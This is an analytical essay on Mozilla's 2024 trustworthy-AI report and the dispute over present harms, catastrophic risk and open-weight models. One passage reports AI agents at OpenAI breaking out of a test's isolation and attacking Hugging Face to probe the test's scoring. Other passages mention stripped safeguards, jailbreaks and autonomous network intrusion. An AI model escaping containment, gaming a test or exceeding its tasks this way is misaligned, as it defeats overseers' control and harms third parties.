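# Mozilla's "Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" and the dispute over frontier risk

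## What the report says and where it came from

*Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, by Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, is a policy report from the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox web browser. Mozilla published it on 22 February 2024 as an update of a 2020 paper. The report argues that governments should deal first with present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, deception, and loss of privacy and jobs. It presents openness, competition and accountability as the way to do this. It objects to policy that starts from catastrophic risk, the risk of sudden harm on a very large scale, such as from AI-aided cyber or biological attacks or from people losing control of an AI system. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

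Mozilla's opponents hold the frontier-risk framing, the view that AI policy should centre on catastrophic and existential risks from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). The disagreement is narrower than Mozilla sometimes makes it sound. Part of the difficulty is that Mozilla developed its position while working on consumer products.

### The 2020 paper

Mozilla settled on AI as its main cause around 2019. In December 2020 it released the final version of *Creating Trustworthy AI* (Mozilla, 2020) and said it would put the $20 million or more it spent each year on movement building toward this topic. Mark Surman, who ran the Mozilla Foundation, described the paper as closer to an action plan than a piece of research.

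The plan covered consumer technology, including social media, search engines, ride-sharing apps, smart home devices, and the algorithms behind lending and hiring. Mozilla acknowledged that governments, police forces and armies also use AI in harmful ways, but left most of that work to other organisations. The plan barely covered catastrophic risk. The closest item in Mozilla's summary of the challenges is a line about bad actors who might exploit AI systems to carry out more sophisticated attacks.

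The paper had two goals, agency and accountability, which Mozilla's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* defines. Agency means that developers design AI from the start with people's control over it in mind, including their privacy and well-being. Accountability means that companies answer for AI systems that discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe. Mozilla expected that even well-designed AI would cause some harm, so it treated accountability as the defence in those cases.

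To reach both goals Mozilla proposed to pull four levers:

- Development norms: how AI builders train, what guidelines they follow, and who takes part in the work.
- Products: new tools and business models with stronger privacy and better user controls.
- Consumer awareness: people who choose trustworthy products where they exist and demand them where they don't.
- Regulation: new laws, wider enforcement of existing ones such as Europe's data protection regulation, and access for regulators to the data they need.

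The browser market was the model for this. According to Mozilla (2025), Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had a 95 percent share, which Firefox cut to 55 percent in a few years. Mozilla also credits regulators who restrained Microsoft, web developers who adopted common standards, and users who switched. "Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" (2024) uses the same story. It is a fair precedent for breaking a monopoly with open code, but a weaker one for catastrophic risk, since nobody worried that a freely available browser would help someone make a biological weapon.

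### Autumn 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year AI had become a subject for heads of government. On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI, with directives on safety, privacy, equity and competition. Two days later the British government opened its AI Safety Summit, whose initial theme was existential risk.

Mozilla timed a letter to come out between the two. The letter's dispute is about a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives access only through its own service. "Open source AI" is a broader and disputed term that may also require open code, training data and documentation, though Mozilla often uses it for open-weight models.

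Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, dated 31 October, concedes that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them. It argues that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. This is an early version of an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a model's release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already allow. The short letter supports the claim only with an appeal to experience.

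Its best-known line rejects the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against "society-scale harm" as "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Because of the word "only", a reader could agree with the line and still want controls on the release of some models. The signatories also ask for investment in openness to support independent research into what AI can do and what harm it causes, give regulators better tools for monitoring large systems, and lower barriers for new companies.

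The letter's 1,821 signatories are an odd mixture. Surman and Camille François of Columbia University come first on the list. Others include the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, serving ministers from France and Taiwan, and several well-known critics of the AI industry, such as Deborah Raji, Joy Buolamwini and Amba Kak. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta also signed, as did three people from the French company Mistral and one from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta and Mistral release open-weight models, so some signatories had a commercial stake in the outcome. The signatories also say they have different views on how developers should manage and release such models. The letter therefore shows wide agreement that openness matters for safety, but it gives little indication of which rules its supporters would accept.

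A week later, Surman and François said more about the rules in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), published on 7 November. They complained that the week's events had made AI look like a choice between "unbridled optimism, or existential fear", and proposed a third path of regulation, open markets and open source. They saw near consensus that AI carries risks, from immediate ones such as discrimination to longer-term ones that researchers were still exploring.

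Surman and François approved of the executive order because it balanced attention to present risks with study of "longer-term, more speculative risks". They also welcomed its instruction to the US Commerce Department to gather views on the dangers and benefits of open-weight models. They were less pleased with the summit, because it relied on self-regulation by AI companies, which they did not count as governance, and hinted at licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to build or release certain models. They warned that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open source AI altogether.

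Most of what the 2024 report says about catastrophic risk is already in this essay and the letter, sometimes in the same words.

### The 2024 update

The web edition lists five authors: Surman, Ayah Bdeir, Lindsey Dodson, Alexis-Brianna Felix and Nik Marda. Much of the 49-page report describes projects at Mozilla and elsewhere, in the order of the four levers. Mozilla had put $30 million into Mozilla.ai, a startup for open source AI, and had released llamafile, which packs a language model into a single file that runs on a laptop. Its Common Voice project had collected speech data in over 100 languages.

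The argument appears mostly in the introduction and the chapter on regulation. Surman and colleagues begin with five challenges. First, they think the public story about AI went wrong because a fight between optimists and "doomers" drew attention away from more practical people. They also think large technology companies and closed models dominate the field, while open source generative AI is still too hard for most people to use or trust. The fourth challenge is that training data from the web carries bias into the models, and the workforce building them lacks diversity. The fifth is that harms are spreading faster than governments can write and apply rules.

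"Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" adds to the 2020 paper the view, which Mozilla says it has "come to believe," that open source and broad market access are key ingredients of agency and accountability. Mozilla had listed monopoly among its challenges in 2020 and was already building open source tools, so this is a change of emphasis more than of direction. The reasoning is roughly that independent researchers and regulators can find a model's faults if they can inspect it, which makes companies easier to hold to account. If outsiders can also build on the model, the argument continues, small firms can compete with large ones, and users get a real choice.

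"Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" says that companies can capture open source for their own ends, and that openness alone will not make a model trustworthy or reduce its risks. Its example is Mistral 7B, an open-weight model released in September 2023. Researchers soon found that the model had no content filters and would give instructions for making bombs and for self-harm. Mistral's founder replied that safety was the job of whoever built an application on the model. The paper deserves credit for including the case, since people from Mistral signed Mozilla's letter a month after the release.

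"Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" lists five next steps for Mozilla: shift the public story about AI, make open source generative AI trustworthy and mainstream, give consumers real choices, invest in the companies and nonprofits doing this work, and help regulators write practical rules. It also makes requests of builders, consumers, investors, civil society groups and policymakers.

The report's request to policymakers matters most for the dispute. Surman and colleagues ask them to put openness and accountability first in new AI rules and to resist licensing, which they say large companies promote "ostensibly as a security measure". Elsewhere they ask for stronger enforcement of competition law and a comprehensive US privacy law. In its post announcing the report, Mozilla said one task for the wider movement was to push back on regulations that would make AI less open.

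### What the authors say about existential risk

"Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" says very little about the dispute over frontier risk. The main passage is two paragraphs in the introduction, which repeat the contrast between "unbridled optimism and existential fear". Optimists, according to the report, think nearly all technology is good and want no restrictions. The other side thinks that AI threatens humanity's existence and "must be constrained" in ways that can limit its benefits and worsen existing risks. The part about limiting benefits and worsening risks is Mozilla's objection to this view, since people who fear extinction don't propose to make existing risks worse.

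The report then places its authors in a third group, the "AI realists", who are cautiously optimistic about AI and dedicated to solving present harms. The label was new, but Surman and François had described the same group in November. This passage also contains the report's one positive claim about catastrophe, the belief that addressing today's problems with openness and transparency will mitigate "both everyday and catastrophic risks". The report gives no separate argument that this would reduce catastrophic risks.

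The report's sharpest criticism is in the chapter on regulation. It says that makers of closed models have presented "hypothetical catastrophic threats" as the most important issue for lawmakers and have neglected existing harms such as bias. The passage from the joint statement about proprietary control follows. Elsewhere there are only scattered remarks. The reading list recommends an essay by Raji, which it summarises as showing why present harms are more urgent than hypothetical existential risks. In the chapter on consumers, the report thanks people with "more extreme perspectives" for raising public awareness, citing a talk by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry.

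"Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is or discuss how one might happen. It links to a profile of Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who warns of human extinction, but does not discuss his reasons or try to rebut the case for existential risk.

The report does not deny that AI could pose catastrophic risks. "Hypothetical" is a dismissive word, but it does not mean impossible, and Surman and colleagues would hardly promise to mitigate catastrophic risks they thought did not exist. Their record on regulation supports this reading. They welcomed the US executive order, and they say Mozilla successfully pushed for the European Union's AI Act to include binding rules on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications. Many people in the frontier-risk camp also wanted binding rules on such models. Surman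 and colleagues disagree with that camp about priorities and remedies. They think present harms should come first and governments should not restrict who may build, release or download powerful models.

### After publication

Mozilla labelled the report version 0.9 and invited comments by email and at public events. It had done the same in 2020, when a draft in May led to a revised final paper in December. This time Mozilla seems not to have published a final version. The web edition was still labelled a draft in July 2026, and a search found no later version.

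A search found no direct reply to the report from anyone in the frontier-risk camp, so their answers have to come from what they wrote elsewhere about the same arguments. *Mozilla Foundation on Trustworthy AI*, part of a guide by the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, recommends the report as an accessible introduction to trustworthiness and safety.

Mozilla kept making the case in March 2024, when it announced a joint letter to the US Commerce Department with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. It also promised a longer submission disputing claims about "unknown unknown" security risks from open models (Mozilla, 2024). At a later meeting with Columbia University, Mozilla and its guests drew up what they called a research agenda for "a different AI safety", built on decentralised tools that outsiders can audit.

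Mozilla's position has changed little since. In July 2026 it signed another open letter, this time with Microsoft, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, warning the US government against restricting open models too heavily. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), wrote that the company did not always agree with the other signatories but shared their belief that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety.

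## Should present harms come before catastrophic risks?

Surman and colleagues never set out their case for putting present harms first in one place. Pieced together, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI harms people now, and the law lags behind.
2. Talk of catastrophe draws lawmakers' attention away from those harms.
3. The catastrophes are hypothetical.
4. So policy should deal with present harms first.

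The claim about harm is easy to defend, but there is little evidence for the claim about lawmakers' attention, and "hypothetical" describes the threats less well than it did in February 2024. Even if all these claims were true, the conclusion would need a further assumption about how to weigh certain harms against uncertain ones.

### Harm now, law later

Surman and colleagues cite people who use AI to deceive and harass others on social media, bias in the criminal justice system, and companies that extract sensitive information from people's online activity. They also mention a Mozilla-funded project that exposes discrimination in the software landlords use to screen tenants. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, give a longer list in Scientific American, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and management software that subjects workers to wage theft.

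The law lags behind AI. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had agreed on the act only in principle when Mozilla finished its report. The United States had no comprehensive privacy law. Surman and colleagues also worried that governments were moving too slowly to deal with AI-generated disinformation in the more than 40 national elections due in 2024.

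For a fuller case, they recommend "AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future", an essay by Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2023, Raji attended one of the closed-door AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer held for lawmakers. In the essay, which *The Atlantic* published the next month, she draws on that experience to argue that present harms are more urgent than hypothetical existential risks. She also described the forum in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Best of AI's *An inside look at Congress's first AI regulation forum* (2023) summarises. Raji thought the meeting, which many technology CEOs attended, did more to rally people than to work out policy. She complained that the CEOs overhyped what AI could do and that too few people from outside the companies attended.

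Raji's account suggests that if lawmakers hear mostly from people who exaggerate AI's powers, they may prepare for the exaggerated version and overlook the faulty systems already in use. But she was describing one meeting, and she was complaining about hype in general, which includes exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated dangers.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The best direct test of whether talk of AI's existential risks distracts from its present harms looked at public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about either AI's existential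 risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in style from affecting the answers. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. One result in the second study fits Mozilla's worry. People rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance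 after adjustment for multiple tests. The third and largest study found no such drop, and its participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or job loss, but it is much weaker evidence about legislators. Someone filling in a survey can rate every risk highly, whereas a committee that holds a hearing on one subject has less time for another. Reading five headlines also differs from spending months in meetings with lobbyists and experts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to political agendas, funding or regulators' attention. The review contrasts the result with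 work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Some political evidence supports Mozilla's position. Of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, three covered subjects close to existential risk. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, but thought national governments and existing international bodies could handle them better. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* adds that Britain set up a taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, whose mandate centres on extreme risks. The essay also counts the European AI Act's section on foundation models as a sign that political effort has shifted towards future risks, though that example is awkward for Mozilla because it lobbied for those rules.

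Elsewhere the pattern is weaker. President Biden's executive order addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as security. The House of Lords committee that took evidence from Mozilla's AI startup largely agreed with Mozilla. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but would not rule out catastrophe.

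Funding for work on present harms does not seem to have stopped either. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. Grants take months to arrange, so this one would not show a slower shift in funding.

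*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses 15 hours of recorded testimony from six US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Leach agrees with Mozilla that existing harms got too little attention, but she blames different ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are defending national values against foreign rivals. Senators often repeated the companies' promises about curing cancer or stopping climate change but left out the qualifications the companies had attached.

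Leach was not testing whether fear of catastrophe displaces other concerns, and catastrophic risk did come up in the hearings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have all warned about extreme risks, testified at one of them. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Still, two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present harms.

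Concern about catastrophic risk probably came to dominate some institutions, particularly the British ones, but probably not lawmaking as a whole. If American lawmakers neglected present harms, optimism about AI seems to be at least as much the reason as fear of it.

### How hypothetical are the threats?

In early 2024 there was a reasonable case for calling catastrophic threats hypothetical. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely because the scenario depends on dubious assumptions about how life, intelligence and technology develop, the AI would run into physical limits, and researchers would have several chances to intervene.

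Parts of the threat have since become easier to observe. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, which had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main aim seems to have been to understand the test's scoring system. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

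The incident suggests that large numbers of AI systems acting together against their developer's intentions is more than a thought experiment, though it is still a long way from a threat to humanity. METR's account is also limited, because three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable.

Tests of hacking ability bear more on deliberate misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time, and no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network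 on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that users of the public version would face. The test shows a dangerous ability but gives little indication of how often anyone will manage to use it against a real company.

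The evidence on biology is more reassuring, though older. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

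So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and there were signs of one. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from a reduction to more than a doubling. The result counts against claims that mid-2025 chatbots could turn beginners into competent virologists. It can't establish what the models of late 2026 would do, or how much they would help an expert.

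The word "hypothetical" fits some of these threats better than others. AI systems have carried out a large unauthorised attack and can break into a fairly secure simulated network. They have not been proven to give novices substantial help in biology, and people can still only reason about human extinction.

### Does an uncertain threat have to wait?

Even if the catastrophic threats were all hypothetical, that would not mean they should come second. People often spend money on dangers that may never arrive, as when they buy fire insurance. The usual comparison between a certain harm and an uncertain one uses expected loss, which is the number of people harmed multiplied by the chance that the harm happens. Multiplying that by the share of the risk a policy would remove gives the expected number of people the policy would spare.

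The table below compares two programmes, of which a government can afford only one. One would reduce the number of people who lose a job, a benefit or their liberty because of a faulty AI decision. The other would reduce the chance of an AI-aided catastrophe that kills 100 million people. All the numbers are invented.

| Harm | People harmed | Chance in a given year | Share of risk removed | People spared per year, on average |
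| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty AI decisions | 50,000 | Certain | 10% | 5,000 |
| Catastrophe | 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Catastrophe, lower estimate | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 |

If the government counted every person harmed equally, the two programmes would do equal good at a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe. At 1 in 1,000, the catastrophe programme would spare twice as many people on average, and the harm prevented would be death. It would also look like a waste of money almost every year, since the catastrophe probably wouldn't have happened anyway. At 1 in 100,000, the programme for present harms would spare fifty times as many people as the catastrophe programme.

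Nobody knows which row to use. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as human extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence, but these are opinions about something that has never happened. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future* argues that claims about an imminent catastrophe are unfalsifiable. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged senators to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims" (Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*), since people have often said that a new technology was beyond human control.

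This objection is serious because an official who may pick any figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 can justify either programme. But not knowing the probability is no reason to treat it as tiny. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. As its title suggests, it argues that the larger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

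The objection is also stronger against estimates of extinction than against estimates of a major cyberattack. Governments can test models for hacking ability, count real attacks and revise their estimates, even if those remain rough.

### Doing both

Many people in the frontier-risk camp reject the choice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that worrying about one danger from AI doesn't usually make people worry less about another. He treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as settling the matter, but a survey of the public can't do that. Gilardi drew a milder conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or" and that people need to understand both sets of problems.

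Some groups that work on present harms partly agree. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to letting superintelligence dominate the debate while existing models already need rules.

A single law can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. If companies had to test models before release, report incidents and let outsiders check their work, regulators would learn more about both discrimination and dangerous abilities. Staff and money are harder to share. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but would put more urgent harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. The two aims conflict most directly over open-weight models, where a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe could remove the openness Mozilla wants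 for accountability.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the division between present harms and catastrophic risks. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she calls the usual picture "decisive", meaning that a superintelligent system causes an existential catastrophe in one sudden event. She thinks this overlooks an "accumulative" path, in which smaller harms, normally treated as matters of ethics or social policy, build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. It proposes specific mechanisms but gives no estimates of likelihood.

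If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk. Surman and colleagues could have used this argument to back their claim about mitigating catastrophic risks, but it would not cover everything on their list. Disinformation that weakens a country's ability to govern itself could plausibly contribute to a slow collapse, while unfair tenant screening mainly harms the tenants. Fixing these two problems would also do little to stop a group of agents from attacking another company. Anyone who dismisses estimates of the probability of a rogue AI as guesswork should have similar doubts about accumulative risk, because nobody knows where its thresholds are.

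## Does openness make AI safer?

Surman and colleagues promise that openness will reduce catastrophic risks as well as everyday ones. There is now good evidence that AI can help defenders deal with flaws in ordinary software, although the best evidence comes from a closed model. The promise is harder to defend for biological weapons, because nobody can take back an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

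In their case for openness, Surman and colleagues argue that outside scrutiny finds faults, that people abuse closed models too, and that it is dangerous for a few companies to control the technology. They also tell policymakers that "we know from experience" that limiting access to new digital technologies does not make people safer.

The premise about scrutiny is the strongest. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain that researchers need a model's weights for several kinds of work on safety and on how models work internally. The filters on closed models can also block legitimate research, such as simulations of online behavior, which must include toxic speech. But to trace a bias to its source, researchers also need the training data, which developers of open-weight models often withhold. Since bias is one of Mozilla's main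 examples of a present harm, open weights alone provide less accountability than its argument requires.

Surman and colleagues concede that openness alone is not enough, and their own example, Mistral 7B, supports this. Researchers found that it would give bomb-making instructions, but they could have found this just as easily in a closed chatbot. The discovery also did not fix the problem, because Mistral left safeguards to whoever built on the model.

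The premise about experience is the weakest. Surman and colleagues give no example of a restriction that failed, and their main precedent is the browser market.

### After the weights are out

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the main objections in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a few months before Mozilla's report. They accepted that open source had so far done more good than harm for most software and most AI, and they thought the models of 2023 did not pose the most extreme dangers. But they expected some models in the near future to be too risky to release, at least until society had better defences.

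Seger and colleagues mainly argue that a release is irreversible. A company can close the account of someone who misuses its service, but once it publishes a model's weights, it can't see what people do with them or withdraw them. People with enough skill and computing power can also remove the model's safeguards, and Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prevent this.

These objections weaken Mozilla's comparison with closed models but do not refute it. People get around the safeguards on closed models too, and Mozilla's reading list includes a study of this with GPT-4. The developer of a closed model can at least respond when it notices, though this is often hard to notice.

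The comparison with open source software has a similar weakness. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, installing the update makes users safer. A model's developer can also publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the dangerous ability it removes will keep the old one. Seger and colleagues add that faults in AI models take longer to research than those in ordinary software and are often harder to fix. They therefore expect openness to help attackers more than defenders as models improve.

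Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, gave a current version of the argument in a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. His main fear, that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second concern is misuse, and he gives biology as an example of a field where attackers might have the advantage. He argues that capable models might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He compares the defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. Amodei presents this as a worry about sufficiently capable models and says tests should confirm it or rule it out.

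### What does a release add?

Mozilla's reply to such worries is to ask about marginal risk. In March 2024, Mozilla and nearly 50 other signatories urged the US Commerce Department to compare open models with closed ones, citing research from Stanford and Princeton. This appears to be the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, whose many co-authors include someone from Mozilla's own AI startup. It sets out six steps for judging a particular kind of misuse:

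1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the added risk.
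6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to software that finds security flaws automatically, and concluded that the marginal risk was low. They knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to automate the search. Attackers, who could be lone hackers, small groups or states, already had free tools. Defenders could run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw isn't enough to break in. Defenders could use AI too, and they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Keeping a model closed wouldn't help much, since a request to find flaws in some code looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or a security engineer.

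That conclusion, from February 2024, depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not helping attackers much more than defenders. Models that can break into a simulated company network without human help give more reason to doubt those assumptions than the chatbots of 2024 did.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a different conclusion about biological risk. They examined a 2023 paper which warned that open models could help untrained people obtain and create pandemic viruses. They thought it identified the threat clearly but did not consider how such people would manage without AI. It also did not compare the model's help with information available online or account for existing defences, such as controls on buying raw materials. Two other studies had found that language models did not significantly improve access to the relevant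 information compared with the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also suspected that information was not the main obstacle.

This shows that the marginal risk was unproven, not that it was low. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, chatbots gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory, which is further evidence that models up to mid-2025 helped them little. But if a later model did help them, the fifth step would look much worse than it does for software. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw in days, whereas people would have to develop and manufacture a vaccine and persuade others to take it.

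Openness can worsen the kind of everyday harm that Mozilla wants governments to address first. Using the six steps, Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had already added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Users could adapt the models to a particular victim and easily get around the safeguards, and some models ran on a phone.

Judging marginal risk also can't settle the whole dispute. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, which many people in the frontier-risk camp fear most. Because a release is permanent, a test on the day of release isn't enough, and Seger and colleagues want developers to consider how people might later modify the model.

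### Firefox and Claude

Researchers tested whether AI helps defenders on Mozilla's own browser in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. The model was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic ran several hundred attempts to turn the flaws into working attacks, at a cost of about $4,000. It succeeded in two cases, and only on a test system without some of a modern browser's protections. Anthropic did not expect the gap between finding and exploiting flaws to last long.

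A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found far more. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of the model had identified. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One flaw in the sample Mozilla published was 20 years old. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

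Users had been less exposed than these numbers suggest, since an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, and Mozilla doesn't normally check whether each flaw would work in a real attack. Still, the Firefox team concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It argued that a browser has a limited number of flaws and that cheap discovery takes away the advantage of an attacker who can spend months looking for one.

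That is plausible for Firefox, where more than 100 people contributed code to the effort and updates reach hundreds of millions of users. A project with two volunteers would struggle to fix 271 bugs, and many organisations are slow to install updates.

The case gives only partial support to Mozilla's argument for open AI. Firefox's code is open, which made it easy for Anthropic to search, but Claude is a closed model. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available when it announced the model in April. Instead, *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to large companies, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 more organisations in June, by which time the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. In October Anthropic gave professionals who qualified access to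 its most capable models with fewer restrictions on security work.

An open-weight model with the same abilities could have found the same bugs, but attackers would have had it on the same day as Mozilla. Limited access gave the defenders a head start, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that restricting technology doesn't make people safer.

It also made the defenders dependent on whoever controlled access. In June, Surman pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the US government had suspended access to Mythos, which unnerved other governments and companies because one country could cut off technology they relied on. The suspension is a better example of the danger of concentrated control than anything in Mozilla's 2024 report.

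### The July 2026 letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July that Mozilla signed, returns to the same questions. The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people can find weaknesses in an open model and develop safeguards. They add that attackers can breach closed models and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

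Amodei's post three days later was partly a response to the letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also agreed with it about competition and customers' control over their technology. But he rejected what he took to be its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

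The signatories were a little more careful than that, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they offered no evidence about which side gains more, and they didn't discuss biology. Amodei's proposal to test models before release would at least produce some evidence.

On 31 July Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, answered the argument about recall, though he was responding to Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, not the new post. He argued that a company can revoke access only for its customers, because that power comes from its contract with them, and that the people Amodei feared "were never customers". Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from companies outside the US government's reach, and millions of open models are already available for download.

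He is right that an American restriction would not remove those models. But some attackers surely are customers of closed services, since Mozilla claims that people abuse closed models too. Nor does the availability of existing models settle whether a company should release a more dangerous one next year.

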